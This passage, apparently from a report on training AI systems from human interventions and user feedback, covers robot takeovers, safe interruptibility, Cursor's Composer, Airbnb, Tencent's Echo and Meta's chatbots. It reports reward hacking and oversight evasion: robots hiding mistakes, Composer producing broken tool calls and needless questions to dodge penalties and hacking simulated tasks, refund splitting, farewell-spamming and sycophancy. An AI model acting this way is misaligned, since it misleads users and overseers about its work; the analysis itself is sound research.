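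One solution is to have software decide when to call a person. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) compares the robot's planned movements with those in successful runs that looked similar. If the plan repeatedly fails to match, the operator takes over, and the robot regains control once its plans match again. Across nine real tasks, this led to more successful policies and took less of the operator's time than manual takeovers. Takeovers no longer depend on whether the operator was watching, but the method could miss a mistake that resembles a successful run.

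*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) automates most of the help as well. Its software chooses between the robot's policy, a correction towards a recorded demonstration, and a programmed routine. People controlled the robot 0.8% of the time, compared with 54% under a standard method, and the average success rate over five tasks was 90% instead of 84%.

So much human help can hide how good the robot's own policy is. The software therefore makes the policy work unassisted for short periods and lengthens them as the policy improves. These trials measure the robot's progress directly, which an absence of takeovers can't do.

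### Avoiding the overseer

A robot can avoid a penalty for takeovers by making fewer mistakes or by making them harder to notice. Suppose each takeover carries a penalty of 1, the robot makes a mistake in 20% of runs, and the operator catches 90% of them. The average penalty is then 0.18 per run. Halving the mistakes would reduce it to 0.09. Blocking the operator's view with the robot's arm, so that only 10% of mistakes are caught, would reduce it to 0.02, and training would therefore favour blocking the view.

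In RLIF, takeovers became rarer as the robots' success improved, which suggests that the robots were fixing their mistakes rather than hiding them. But the simulated overseers could see everything, and a robot arm on a table can hide little from a person standing beside it, so the results don't settle whether robots learn to hide mistakes in practice.

The Road Runner agent found a gap in its oversight. It could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level, which the blocker was supposed to prevent. After 16 million frames, it learned to wait to be killed in the top right corner of the screen, where the blocker didn't detect the danger. The extra points rewarded this behaviour, so the penalty for blocked moves was not the only cause, but the case still shows that ordinary trial and error can find situations an overseer misses.

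In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong responded mathematically to the related worry that agents will learn to resist interruption. A robot might, for example, earn a reward of 1 for fetching a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting one indoors. If it rains half the time, and the operator carries the robot inside before it finishes whenever it rains, going out earns only 0.5 on average. A robot that learns from these averages will stay indoors, even though nobody wanted it to.

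Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, avoids this problem. It values an action by

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action the robot could take next. The formula ignores what the operator actually made it do next, so going outside keeps its full value. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is "safely interruptible" in this sense, and that Sarsa, a method that learns from the action actually taken, can be modified to be so too.

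The proof requires that interruptions change only what the robot does, without adding a penalty. The robot must also sometimes continue without interruption, so that it can learn what would have happened, and it must keep exploring a finite environment. RLIF deliberately breaks the first condition, because the penalty is its only source of information about the task. The theorem therefore does not apply to it. A team must choose between a robot that is indifferent to takeovers and one that learns from them as penalties.

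Rewarding takeovers has the opposite risk. If Q-OIL used a single value estimate, its bonus for human control would spread back to the mistakes that made people intervene, and the robot could learn to repeat them. The method prevents this with a second estimate that leaves the bonus out. When Teegavarapu and colleagues removed this safeguard, success fell as the bonus grew.

### From robots to software agents

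None of these experiments involved software agents, but DAgger's main lesson should apply to them. A shop that trains its refund agent only on conversations handled by its best staff gives it no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Staff could provide those examples by taking over conversations the agent has already mishandled. They may spend the first few messages working out what happened, so the shop should be cautious about training the agent to imitate those messages, just as ROVE treats an operator's first movements with caution.

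Speed is a bigger problem. Saunders and colleagues could slow the games down for their overseer, but a software agent may issue ten refunds before anyone can stop it. Pausing the agent before risky actions gives people time to react, but it also creates the long queues of approval requests that tire reviewers.

The original mistake is also harder to see. An agent may misread an order at step 3, and the reviewer may intervene only at step 18, when the agent sends a polite message. Software has an advantage over robots here because the trace records every step. In a test copy of the shop's systems, the team can restart the run from step 3 with the order read correctly and check whether the problem disappears. The team should also record why people intervened, because RLIF would penalise the agent even when a user stopped it only because they had what they needed to continue alone.

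Software agents may also have more ways to avoid an overseer. If the shop requires approval for refunds over 50 dollars and penalises the agent for each rejection, the agent could learn to split a 120-dollar refund into three payments of 40. Checking the total refunded on each order would remove the benefit of splitting refunds.

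## Deployed systems that learn from people at work

A robot's operator supervises one machine at a time, but a software company can collect feedback from thousands of people as they work. Most of them don't think of themselves as reviewers. A programmer accepts or ignores a suggestion to finish a program, and the company interprets that choice as a judgement of the suggestion.

Airbnb, Tencent and the code editor company Cursor have each described a deployed system that learns from people at work. The companies chose what to measure and publish, and nobody outside them has repeated the measurements.

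### Cursor Tab: learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, so it handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how Cursor trains the model on accepted and rejected suggestions.

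Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes no model could predict what the user is about to write. One remedy is a separate filter. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival to Cursor, used 11 features to score each situation, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to withhold suggestions.

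In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Showing a suggestion is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of acceptance, p, is above 25%. For any other cut-off c, the designers can set the reward to 1 − c for an acceptance and −c for a rejection, which gives an average reward of p − c. The cut-off also determines how many rejections one acceptance makes up for, which is three at 25%.

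This simple reward favours trivial suggestions. A closing bracket that users accept 95% of the time gets an average reward of 0.70, while a ten-line function that they accept 40% of the time gets 0.15. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size, which could correct for this.

Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method, which relies on the formula

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a|s)\big].$$

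J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's suggestion (or its choice to show nothing), and R is the reward. Moving the weights in the direction ∇ log π(a|s) makes that suggestion more likely. Training moves them in this direction when the user accepts the suggestion and in the opposite direction when the user rejects it. On average, these updates raise the reward.

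The formula holds only if the suggestions come from the current version of the model. Suppose an old version often suggested unwanted comments, and one update almost stopped this. The old records still contain thousands of rejected comments, so further training on them would keep making the model less likely to suggest comments, perhaps even where users want them. To get new data, Cursor has to release each version to users and see how they respond, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per round.

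The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor doesn't give the old acceptance rate, but if it was 30%, the change looks like this:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 79 |
| Accepted | 30 | 30 |
| Rejected | 70 | 49 |

With 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% relative increase in the acceptance rate, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), assuming the same number of requests. This holds regardless of the old acceptance rate. The main benefit was fewer interruptions. The figures don't measure whether the accepted code was any better.

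### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains it on live use.

Developers train most coding agents in simulations of a user's computer, but the person who gives the agent instructions and reacts to its work is much harder to simulate. The agent may also behave differently in a simulation. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Sequoia Capital interview, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says the model sometimes recognises a fake environment and tries tricks to get a better reward there.

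The live training cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards.
2. The training software adjusts the model's weights.
3. The team runs the new version on several sets of test tasks to check that it hasn't become noticeably worse.
4. If the results are good, users get the new version, and the cycle starts again.

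The whole cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Rewards from real use are so noisy that each update needs a large batch of data. In a simulation, the agent can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and a method such as GRPO compares the attempts. A real user's task normally runs once. If the user is unhappy, the agent may have done badly or the task may have been very hard, and the team can separate these causes only by averaging over many users.

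Live training can't create a good agent from scratch either. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that people won't use a bad model, so they won't give it feedback. Cursor therefore teaches a model reasoning and tool use in simulation before releasing it for live training.

In A/B tests, which compare versions on different groups of users, live training improved Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. If 80% of edits stayed before and the gain is relative, 81.8% stayed afterwards. A test would need about 7,300 edits per group to have a good chance of detecting this difference. Cursor can easily collect that many, but most companies couldn't in five hours.

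The three measures may not be independent, because people who wait less may also complain less. The share of edits that users keep is also an incomplete measure of quality, because the agent can raise it by avoiding difficult edits. Suppose 70 of 100 requests are easy and 30 are hard, and users keep 90% of easy edits and 50% of hard ones. Skipping the hard requests would raise the share kept from 78% to 90%, but the number of edits kept would fall from 78 to 63.

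| | Agent edits every time | Agent asks a question on half of the hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| Edits made | 100 | 85 |
| Edits kept | 78 | 70.5 |
| Share of edits kept | 78% | 83% |

The share rises by 5 points even though the agent is no better at writing code and completes less work. In live training, Composer did learn to avoid some edits this way.

### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

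Composer has to write a valid tool call to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never led to a negative reward.

The arithmetic of training is enough to explain the broken calls, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Suppose success earns a reward of +1 and failure earns −1, and the agent completes a certain kind of task 20% of the time. A real attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. Discarding an example leaves the weights unchanged, which has the same effect as a reward of zero in a simple policy gradient method. Because the average reward for real attempts is negative, training makes them less likely. The probabilities of the agent's options must add up to one, so broken calls become more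 likely, even though they are never directly rewarded.

On a task that the agent completes 90% of the time, a real attempt earns +0.8 on average, so training encourages the agent to try. The broken calls therefore accumulate on the hardest tasks, and discarding them hides the failures that developers most need to see.

Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. When a broken call gets a reward of −1, any task with some chance of success is worth attempting. A shop could make the same mistake by leaving out every refund conversation that ended in a software error, which might seem like harmless data cleaning. Cursor Tab also gives zero reward for doing nothing, but its designers wanted the model to have that option.

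The other problem was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, so any one of these questions might have looked sensible. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply.

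According to Jackson and colleagues, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed because of a quirk in the reward function. They don't describe the quirk, but a reward that only deducts points would have this effect. If a kept edit earns 0 and a rejected one earns −1, an edit with a 95% chance of being kept earns −0.05 on average. A question earns 0, so asking is always at least as good as editing. If a kept edit earned +1 instead, the same edit would earn 0.9 on average, and asking would be better only when the chance of the edit being kept was below 50%.

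Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of editing, but it has not published the new function. In the deduction-only example, a penalty of 0.2 for each question would make editing worthwhile whenever the chance of success was above 80%. If the penalty were too high, the agent would guess when it should ask.

### Whether real users make hacking easier to catch

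Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit any part of the data pipeline. But they argue that live training also makes hacks easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that exploits a flaw just gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object. Each attempted hack therefore helps developers find a flaw they can fix.

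This is a reasonable point about hacks that annoy people. Unlike simulated tasks, deployed systems have customers who can complain or cancel their subscriptions, which gives the company evidence that doesn't depend on the reward.

However, Cursor's two examples don't show that users made the difference. Users may well have disliked the broken tool calls, but their reactions couldn't correct the model while the pipeline was discarding the examples that contained them. In the other case, Cursor credits monitoring, which a team can also do in simulation. In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* described two hacks that the company had found with automated monitoring tools in simulated tasks, where the agent had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one, the agent found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the details of a deleted function. In the other,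 it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside software interface.

The argument is weakest for hacks that please users. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want", but reward hacking happens when it doesn't capture that. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users who couldn't see an error rewarded the model for hiding it. Real users could likewise reward a program that looks finished but contains a hidden fault. Even when users notice a problem, they have to live with it until the company finds the cause.

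Composer's users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but an agent working on a longer task in the background might report back only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete result. It will also be harder to tell which step was responsible for the result. In Composer 2.5's simulated training, Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of a mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates what the model would have done with the hint. It then trains the model to do the same without the hint. This corrects one bad tool call without treating the hundreds of other calls in the task as mistakes.

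### Airbnb's notes and the waiting customer

Cursor infers people's judgements from their behaviour, while Airbnb asks its support workers directly. The workers make four kinds of note on each case, and Zhao and colleagues give examples of how each kind can conflict with the reply the worker sends.

| Worker's note | What it helps to train | Example of a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two drafts is better | The model that writes replies | The worker prefers draft A but uses draft B |
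| Whether they would use the draft, and why | The model that writes replies | The worker rejects a draft for its formatting, then uses the same formatting |
| How relevant each document is | The models that find and rank documents | The worker explains a cancellation policy but marks that policy as irrelevant |
| Which documents are missing | The model that finds documents | The worker quotes a refund amount but doesn't record the information behind it |

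Zhao and colleagues call the share of notes without a conflict "agreement", but it measures whether workers are consistent with their own replies, not whether they are right. A worker who always chose the first draft, sent it unchanged, marked every document as relevant and reported nothing missing would create few or no conflicts. The draft may also influence the reply that Zhao and colleagues use to check the notes, as GPT-4's suggested tags influenced the crowdworkers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

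Agreement was higher in the live system than in the old spreadsheet-based process, rising from 64% to 83% for preferences between drafts, from 72% to 78% for decisions about using them, and from 44% to 92% for the relevance of documents. The timing of the notes probably doesn't explain this, since delay made almost no difference to these three kinds of note in Airbnb's separate test. The tool may have helped, and so may having the notes written by people who had handled the case.

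Delay lowered agreement on missing documents, perhaps because workers forget what they had to look up. Workers who have a customer to answer can therefore write better notes, because they have just needed the information.

Airbnb's pilot used a messaging channel where workers had hours to reply, so it can't show what happens when a customer is waiting. In live chat, workers might rush the notes or accept a draft just because it was ready, as some people under deadlines did in the experiments on AI advice. For faster channels, Zhao and colleagues recommend recording missing documents immediately if a short delay is acceptable, and leaving the other notes until after the reply.

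Writing the notes also takes time. The median for each note was one to two minutes, but some took much longer. Even after Zhao and colleagues excluded the most extreme times, the averages for the four notes add up to 10 minutes per case, or nearly two hours a day at 11 cases a day. Airbnb reports that the 40 workers stayed about as productive as colleagues who wrote no notes, so some of the recorded time may have been spent on other work. Zhao and colleagues warn that workers could tire of the task over a longer period, and suggest rotating it among them.

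Retraining on the notes improved every measure on stored cases, but so did retraining on labels from the old process.

| Measure | Original models | Trained on old-process labels | Trained on live notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents among the first 75 found | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| Share of the top eight documents that are relevant | 36% | 39% | 41% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
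| Overlap with the documents a person would cite | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Score for facts and policy | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The old-process labels alone account for 41% to 70% of each gain. The live notes therefore add much less than the total improvement, even on test cases that favour models trained on them.

Automatically filtering out inconsistent notes improved retrieval and citations but barely changed helpfulness. With the filter, the models found 71% of relevant documents instead of 67%, and the citation score rose from 0.112 to 0.131. Training on a mixture of old and new notes worked better than training on new notes alone, even for recent cases.

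The benefit depended heavily on the model. With a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama, helpfulness rose from 0.37 to 0.64, but with the 70-billion-parameter version it rose only from 0.63 to 0.64. A company that already uses a strong model may gain little in helpfulness from this kind of retraining.

### Echo: learning from the code users leave behind

Cursor Tab's reward records that a programmer rejected a suggestion, but not what the programmer wrote instead. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer's own code to train the code-completion model in CodeBuddy, a Tencent product. At the time of the study, over 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud used it each day and made an average of 273 requests each.

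The method works as follows:

1. When the model receives a request, the software notes the text just before and just after the cursor.
2. It watches the gap between these two pieces of text as the user accepts, edits or replaces suggestions.
3. When the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the software takes whatever is in the gap as the final answer.
4. A language model shortens this code to the part that would have made a useful suggestion at the time of the request.
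5. Automatic checks remove examples with errors, passwords or malicious code.
6. The completion model learns to produce the remaining examples directly.

In terms of the theory of learning from edits, Echo treats the user's final text as a demonstration, so it can learn even when the user ignores its suggestion.

Some training examples are empty, which teaches the model to suggest nothing. With 50,000 training examples, one empty example for every ten with code worked best. A higher share made the model too reluctant to make suggestions. Dong and colleagues also used fewer very short examples, such as closing brackets, and more of medium length.

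| Users | Suggestions accepted | Share of code written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud staff, over five months | 25.7% → 35.7% | 35.2% → 38.3% |
| External users | 25.0% → 37.6% | 36.1% → 40.6% |

Among Tencent Cloud staff, the acceptance rate rose by 39% in relative terms, but the share of code written by AI rose by only 9%. The new model may have made fewer or shorter suggestions. If so, part of the increase in acceptance rate came from avoiding unwanted suggestions, as with Cursor Tab.

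The staff figures also don't isolate the effect of learning from users. Dong and colleagues repeatedly changed how they extracted, shortened, filtered and mixed the examples during the five months. They describe no group that kept the original model throughout, so changes in the users or their projects could have contributed to the improvement. The external figures, which compare two named models, suggest that the improvement wasn't limited to the staff whose code supplied the training data. In a separate offline test, using more examples (up to 200,000) generally improved the model's Python suggestions. That test measured how closely suggestions matched reference code, not whether they were correct.

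Dong and colleagues call the code that users leave behind "irrefutable ground truth", but later acknowledge that it might be a temporary compromise, such as a quick hack, and that the method needs a better way to judge quality.

Another weakness is that the final code may include the model's own suggestions. AI wrote over a third of the code in these sessions, so many training examples could contain text that an earlier version of the model produced and a user left unchanged. If users tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, the model could learn it from its own output and suggest it more often.

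### Right, or cheaper to keep than to fix

All three coding systems treat code that a user accepts or keeps as a success, but the user may have missed a fault or decided it wasn't worth fixing.

A suggestion might repeat twenty lines from elsewhere in the program. Replacing them with a call to the existing code would take the user five minutes and save that user only two, so the user keeps the copy. Another programmer might later spend an hour updating both versions. Dong and colleagues rely on users being responsible for the final result, but here someone else does most of the extra work. A careful user may also miss the duplication, as programmers missed most of the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

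Later events could help tell these cases apart. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, suggests checking whether the code passed review by colleagues, whether it was still running two months later, and how many incidents it caused. A company could also look for code that was quickly rewritten and ask a sample of users about their choices. The table shows what one might expect to find.

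| Later evidence | The edit was right | The user knowingly kept a flaw | The user missed a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same user rewrites it within days | Rare | Common | Rare unless it fails |
| A colleague objects in code review | Rare | Common | Sometimes |
| An engineer traces an incident to it | Rare | Sometimes | More common |
| The user, when asked, would write it the same way | Yes | No | Yes |
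| It is still there after two months | Usually | Often | Often |

Survival alone is the weakest evidence of code quality, because bad code can last for years when nobody wants to touch it and good code is removed when a product changes. Incidents are more informative, but they are rare and may have several causes. For Airbnb, comparable evidence would include whether the customer wrote again about the same problem and whether a supervisor later reversed the decision.

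A team also needs a baseline, since people rewrite code they wrote by hand too. Comparing accepted suggestions directly with handwritten code would be misleading if users mostly accept suggestions for easy code. Cursor could instead hide a random 1% of suggestions and compare how much code people rewrite over the following months when suggestions are shown and when they are hidden. At 400 million requests a day, even 1% would affect up to 4 million requests daily.

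These outcomes arrive too late to guide each update. Two months contain 288 five-hour cycles, so Cursor would have replaced the model many times before learning what happened to the code. The company could still use late outcomes to check its reward. If users rewrite highly rewarded edits as often as other edits, the reward may be measuring convenience more than quality.

### The EU rule on feedback loops

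Article 15, paragraph 4 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. The paragraph doesn't set a numerical limit or say how often a system may retrain.

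The rule does not apply yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of recent amendments by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services must comply from 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The European Union made the amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites delays in preparing the technical standards that companies need to comply.

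A system that ranks job applicants could count as high-risk, though ordinary code completion and shop refunds normally would not. Suppose such a system shows recruiters the top 10 of 100 applicants and learns from whom they invite. If it wrongly ranks people with career breaks near the bottom, recruiters never see them, so the system gets no evidence that it was wrong. The developer could reduce this risk by also showing recruiters a few applicants chosen at random and giving the recruiters' decisions on those applicants extra weight in training.

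Frequent retraining also raises the legal question of whether an update counts as a "substantial modification" under the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition, which covers changes that the developer did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the requirements) and that affect compliance or alter the system's intended purpose. A developer that wants to update a high-risk system every few hours therefore has good reason to describe the retraining process, including the tests each new version must pass, in that first assessment.

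## Deployed chat systems that learn from users' reactions

Someone who asks a chatbot about a sore knee or a break-up usually can't test the answer the way a programmer can run suggested code before keeping it. Their reaction therefore mostly shows how the answer felt to read. Meta and OpenAI have both described what happened when they trained chat models on such reactions.

### Meta's love reactions

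Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company turned these hearts into a reward.

Meta chose hearts because they were correlated with continued use. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts among a new user's first-day reactions was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already like the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back.

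The method has three steps:

1. Meta collected a million examples, each with an answer, up to ten turns of conversation before it, and a label for whether the user left a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so the team oversampled them to make up 10% of the data.
2. It trained a classifier, based on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, to estimate the chance of a heart.
3. It trained a 70-billion-parameter chat model on three rewards: helpfulness and safety, both learned from annotators' comparisons, and the predicted chance of a heart. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training favoured the one that scored best.

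A missing heart can mean that the user disliked the answer, liked it and moved on, or never uses the button. The classifier treated all three the same. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the data barely helped, so Meta relied on the safety reward to counteract the low scores.

### What a correlation of 0.95 validates

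Before training on the classifier's scores, Meta checked whether the scores could predict users' reactions to a new model. It had ten chat models answer the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each model's average score with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten models, the true value could plausibly be from 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would be useful. Meta concludes that it can use the score, alongside other checks, to stop releases that would earn fewer hearts.

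The correlation doesn't show that hearts mark good answers. Han and colleagues found that the classifier was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. The correlation is also weak evidence about single answers, because errors on individual prompts largely cancel out in an average over 10,000. The classifier scored a message with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time.

Another limit is that Meta had not trained any of the ten models to raise the score. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, and users often left hearts as they ended a chat. Suppose users leave a heart on 0.2% of closing messages, twice the average rate, whatever the messages say. If "bye" appears only in closing messages, it will coincide with twice the average rate of hearts without causing any. A model trained on the score could then raise it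 by saying "bye" more often, even if users left no more hearts. Comparing ten models that use the word about equally often would not reveal this flaw.

### More hearts, less help

Meta compared three versions of the chat model in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
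| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

With the margin of error, the 9.7% gain could be anywhere from 0.7% to 18.7%, and the 28% gain from 18.7% to 37.4%. Both gains are probably real, but the larger one amounts to 280 extra hearts per million messages, so it doesn't show what most users thought of the change.

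Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so only the gaps between them are informative. If the gap of 0.25 between the first and last versions held for every prompt, annotators would prefer the first version's answer to the last version's 56% of the time. By the same calculation, they would prefer it to the middle version's answer 52% of the time. Safety violations rose by less than 1.5 points, and it's hard to rule out chance without knowing the number of test prompts.

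The team read the answers and found that the tone had become more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight also learned to end conversations before the user had finished, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" One user who kept typing gibberish got a farewell every time.

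Meta lists the middle version as free of visible reward hacking, but that version's use of "bye" had nearly tripled. A shop would also have good reason to worry about the missing questions, since its agent may need to ask for a photograph before refunding a kettle.

Adding the rewards together lets a higher chance of getting a heart make up for a less helpful answer. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is already high, but they haven't tested this.

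### CharacterFlywheel

Meta also lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 generations of the model behind these characters, released between March 2024 and March 2025. Here the main training signal comes from paid annotators, and users' reactions have a smaller role. Each generation goes through a cycle:

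1. The team samples recent conversations, removes private or unsafe material and near-duplicates, and limits any one character to 3% of the sample.
2. Annotators read the character's description and the conversation, then choose the more engaging of two answers. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor answers.
3. The team trains reward models on these choices.
4. The chat model learns to imitate high-scoring answers, then trains by reinforcement learning, most recently with a variant of GRPO.
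5. Some users get the new model for a week while others keep the old one.

The weekly test measures "breadth", the average share of the test period in which a user is active, and "depth", the amount of activity among people who use the product at all. Training on conversations with the latest model instead of earlier ones raised breadth by 1.6% and depth by 10.6%.

Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices in that month's batch but only 57.2% in October's. Once Meta added the October data, accuracy on the October batch rose to 72.1%.

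In another experiment, three annotators judged each pair of answers. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair did as well as one trained only on pairs where all three annotators agreed. Both were right about 71% of the time on unanimous pairs, compared with 67% for an untrained model. When tested against one random label per pair, though, the trained and untrained models all scored 59% to 60%. Noisy labels may therefore be good enough for training but too noisy to measure the improvement.

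### Four faults in users' reactions

Nie and colleagues trained classifiers to predict several reactions, including whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes or leave a thumbs-up. In a small study, these two predictions mostly matched the annotators' reward model on which versions were better. The team still decided against using them as rewards in reinforcement learning, because they had four faults.

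| Fault | What users do | What a model may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Ignore an early clarifying question and react to the final answer | To give long answers instead of asking |
| Reactions at farewells | Leave a thumbs-up as they say thank you or good night | To flatter and say goodbye |
| Rates that differ by type of chat | Give a different mix of positive and negative reactions in romantic role-play than in image requests | To score the type of chat, not the answer |
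| Carry-over from earlier turns | React to how the whole conversation has gone | To score the user's mood, not the latest answer |

Delayed feedback and farewells can change which of two answers to the same message scores higher. If the kettle customer ignores the request for a photograph and gives a thumbs-up when the refund arrives, the classifier learns to score an immediate refund higher than asking for a photograph.

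The type of chat and the user's earlier mood mostly shift the scores of all answers to a message up or down together. GRPO cancels these shifts, but they distort comparisons between conversations. They also make a classifier's accuracy misleading, because the classifier may predict thumbs-up well from the context while learning little about the answers.

The annotators' reward model had a similar problem. When Meta picked prompts with low average scores to find difficult ones, role-play and romantic chats were over-represented by a factor of four, because long conversations tended to score lower. The team now looks for prompts whose answers vary widely in score.

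Meta kept the predictions of thumbs-up and continued chat only to help rank candidate answers for the chat model to imitate. This limits the damage in any one round, because ranking can only pick from answers the model already gives. Suppose 1% of answers end in a needless goodbye and the ranking always prefers them. With four candidates per message, a goodbye wins 3.9% of the time. If the model learns to match that rate and the team repeats the process, the share rises to 15% and then 47%. The other scores in Meta's ranking should slow this rise, but a team would need to keep checking for it.

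### The failed version 12

Before each release, Meta calculates how often its reward models score the new version's answers above the old one's. For version 12, this win rate was 70.7% on users' conversations but only 43.7% on internal testers'. When real users tried it, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9% (margin of error −5.6% to −0.2%). Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model scored too highly. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

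Their own results give the 65% limit little support. Version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on users' conversations and was one of the most successful releases, with breadth up 8.8% and depth up 11.2%. Version 11 also exceeded the limit and did well. Version 12, which failed, stood out for the gap between its two win rates, but a single failure is weak evidence for any rule.

The paper cites version 12 as a reason to keep users' reactions out of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't say that this version trained on those reactions. The inflated win rate came from a reward model based on annotators' choices, so careful annotation evidently doesn't prevent a model from exploiting a reward.

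Fixing the reward may not remove an unwanted behavior either. In one test, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the reward model's input, so emojis could no longer affect the score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chat model copying the style of earlier turns, and they now clean the training conversations as well.

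### Engagement and the user's good

Nie and colleagues state that their goal is to increase engagement. This is a natural choice for an entertainment product, and it takes more commitment for users to come back than to tap a heart. But the measure doesn't distinguish someone who enjoys an hour's chat from someone who wishes they could stop. Meta's tests of new versions cover safety, needless refusals, tone and how well characters follow instructions, but not whether users are better off.

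A company can't take rising use of its chatbot as evidence that its users are doing well, because heavy use can go with poor wellbeing. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that the chatbot harmed them, since lonely people may chat more.

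### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to favour agreement or flattery over accuracy, became widely known through an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

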